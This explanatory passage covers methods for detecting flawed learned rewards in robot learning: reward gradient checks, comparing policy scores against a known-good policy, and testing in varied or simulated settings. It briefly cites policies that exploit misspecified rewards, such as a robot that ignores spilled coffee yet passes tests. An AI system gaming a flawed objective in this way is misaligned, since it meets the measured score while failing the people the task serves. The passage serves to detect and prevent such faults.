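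Designers can also calculate how a reward would change if each measurement increased slightly, as Tien and colleagues did for the feeding reward. A correct reward should rise as the spoon approaches the mouth and fall once the spoon goes past it. The learned reward kept rising, so the error could be found without training another policy. This method works well for one suspicious measurement, but errors that involve many measurements together are harder to recognise.

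The most direct test is to train a policy and watch what it does. If it performs badly, the designer can compare its score under the learned reward with that of a policy known to be good. The reward is wrong if the bad policy scores higher, as in the feeding task, but if the good policy scores higher, the training failed. For the simulated runner with the largest dataset, the good policy scored 816 and the trained policy scored 191, so the reward was probably adequate and more training might have helped. This comparison requires a good policy, which may not exist for a new task.

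Watching a policy is expensive, and on a real robot it can be dangerous. A good result may also depend on the learning algorithm, as it did for the Hungry Thirsty rewards in Booth and colleagues' study. People can miss faults that the camera doesn't show, and testing in one room shows only how the reward works there. The robot that ignored spills would pass every test with a half-full mug. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments small differences between rewards can cause large differences in performance, so designers should test with fuller mugs, rearranged desks and people approaching from other directions. Where possible, they should run these tests in simulation first, because the arm may spill the coffee.
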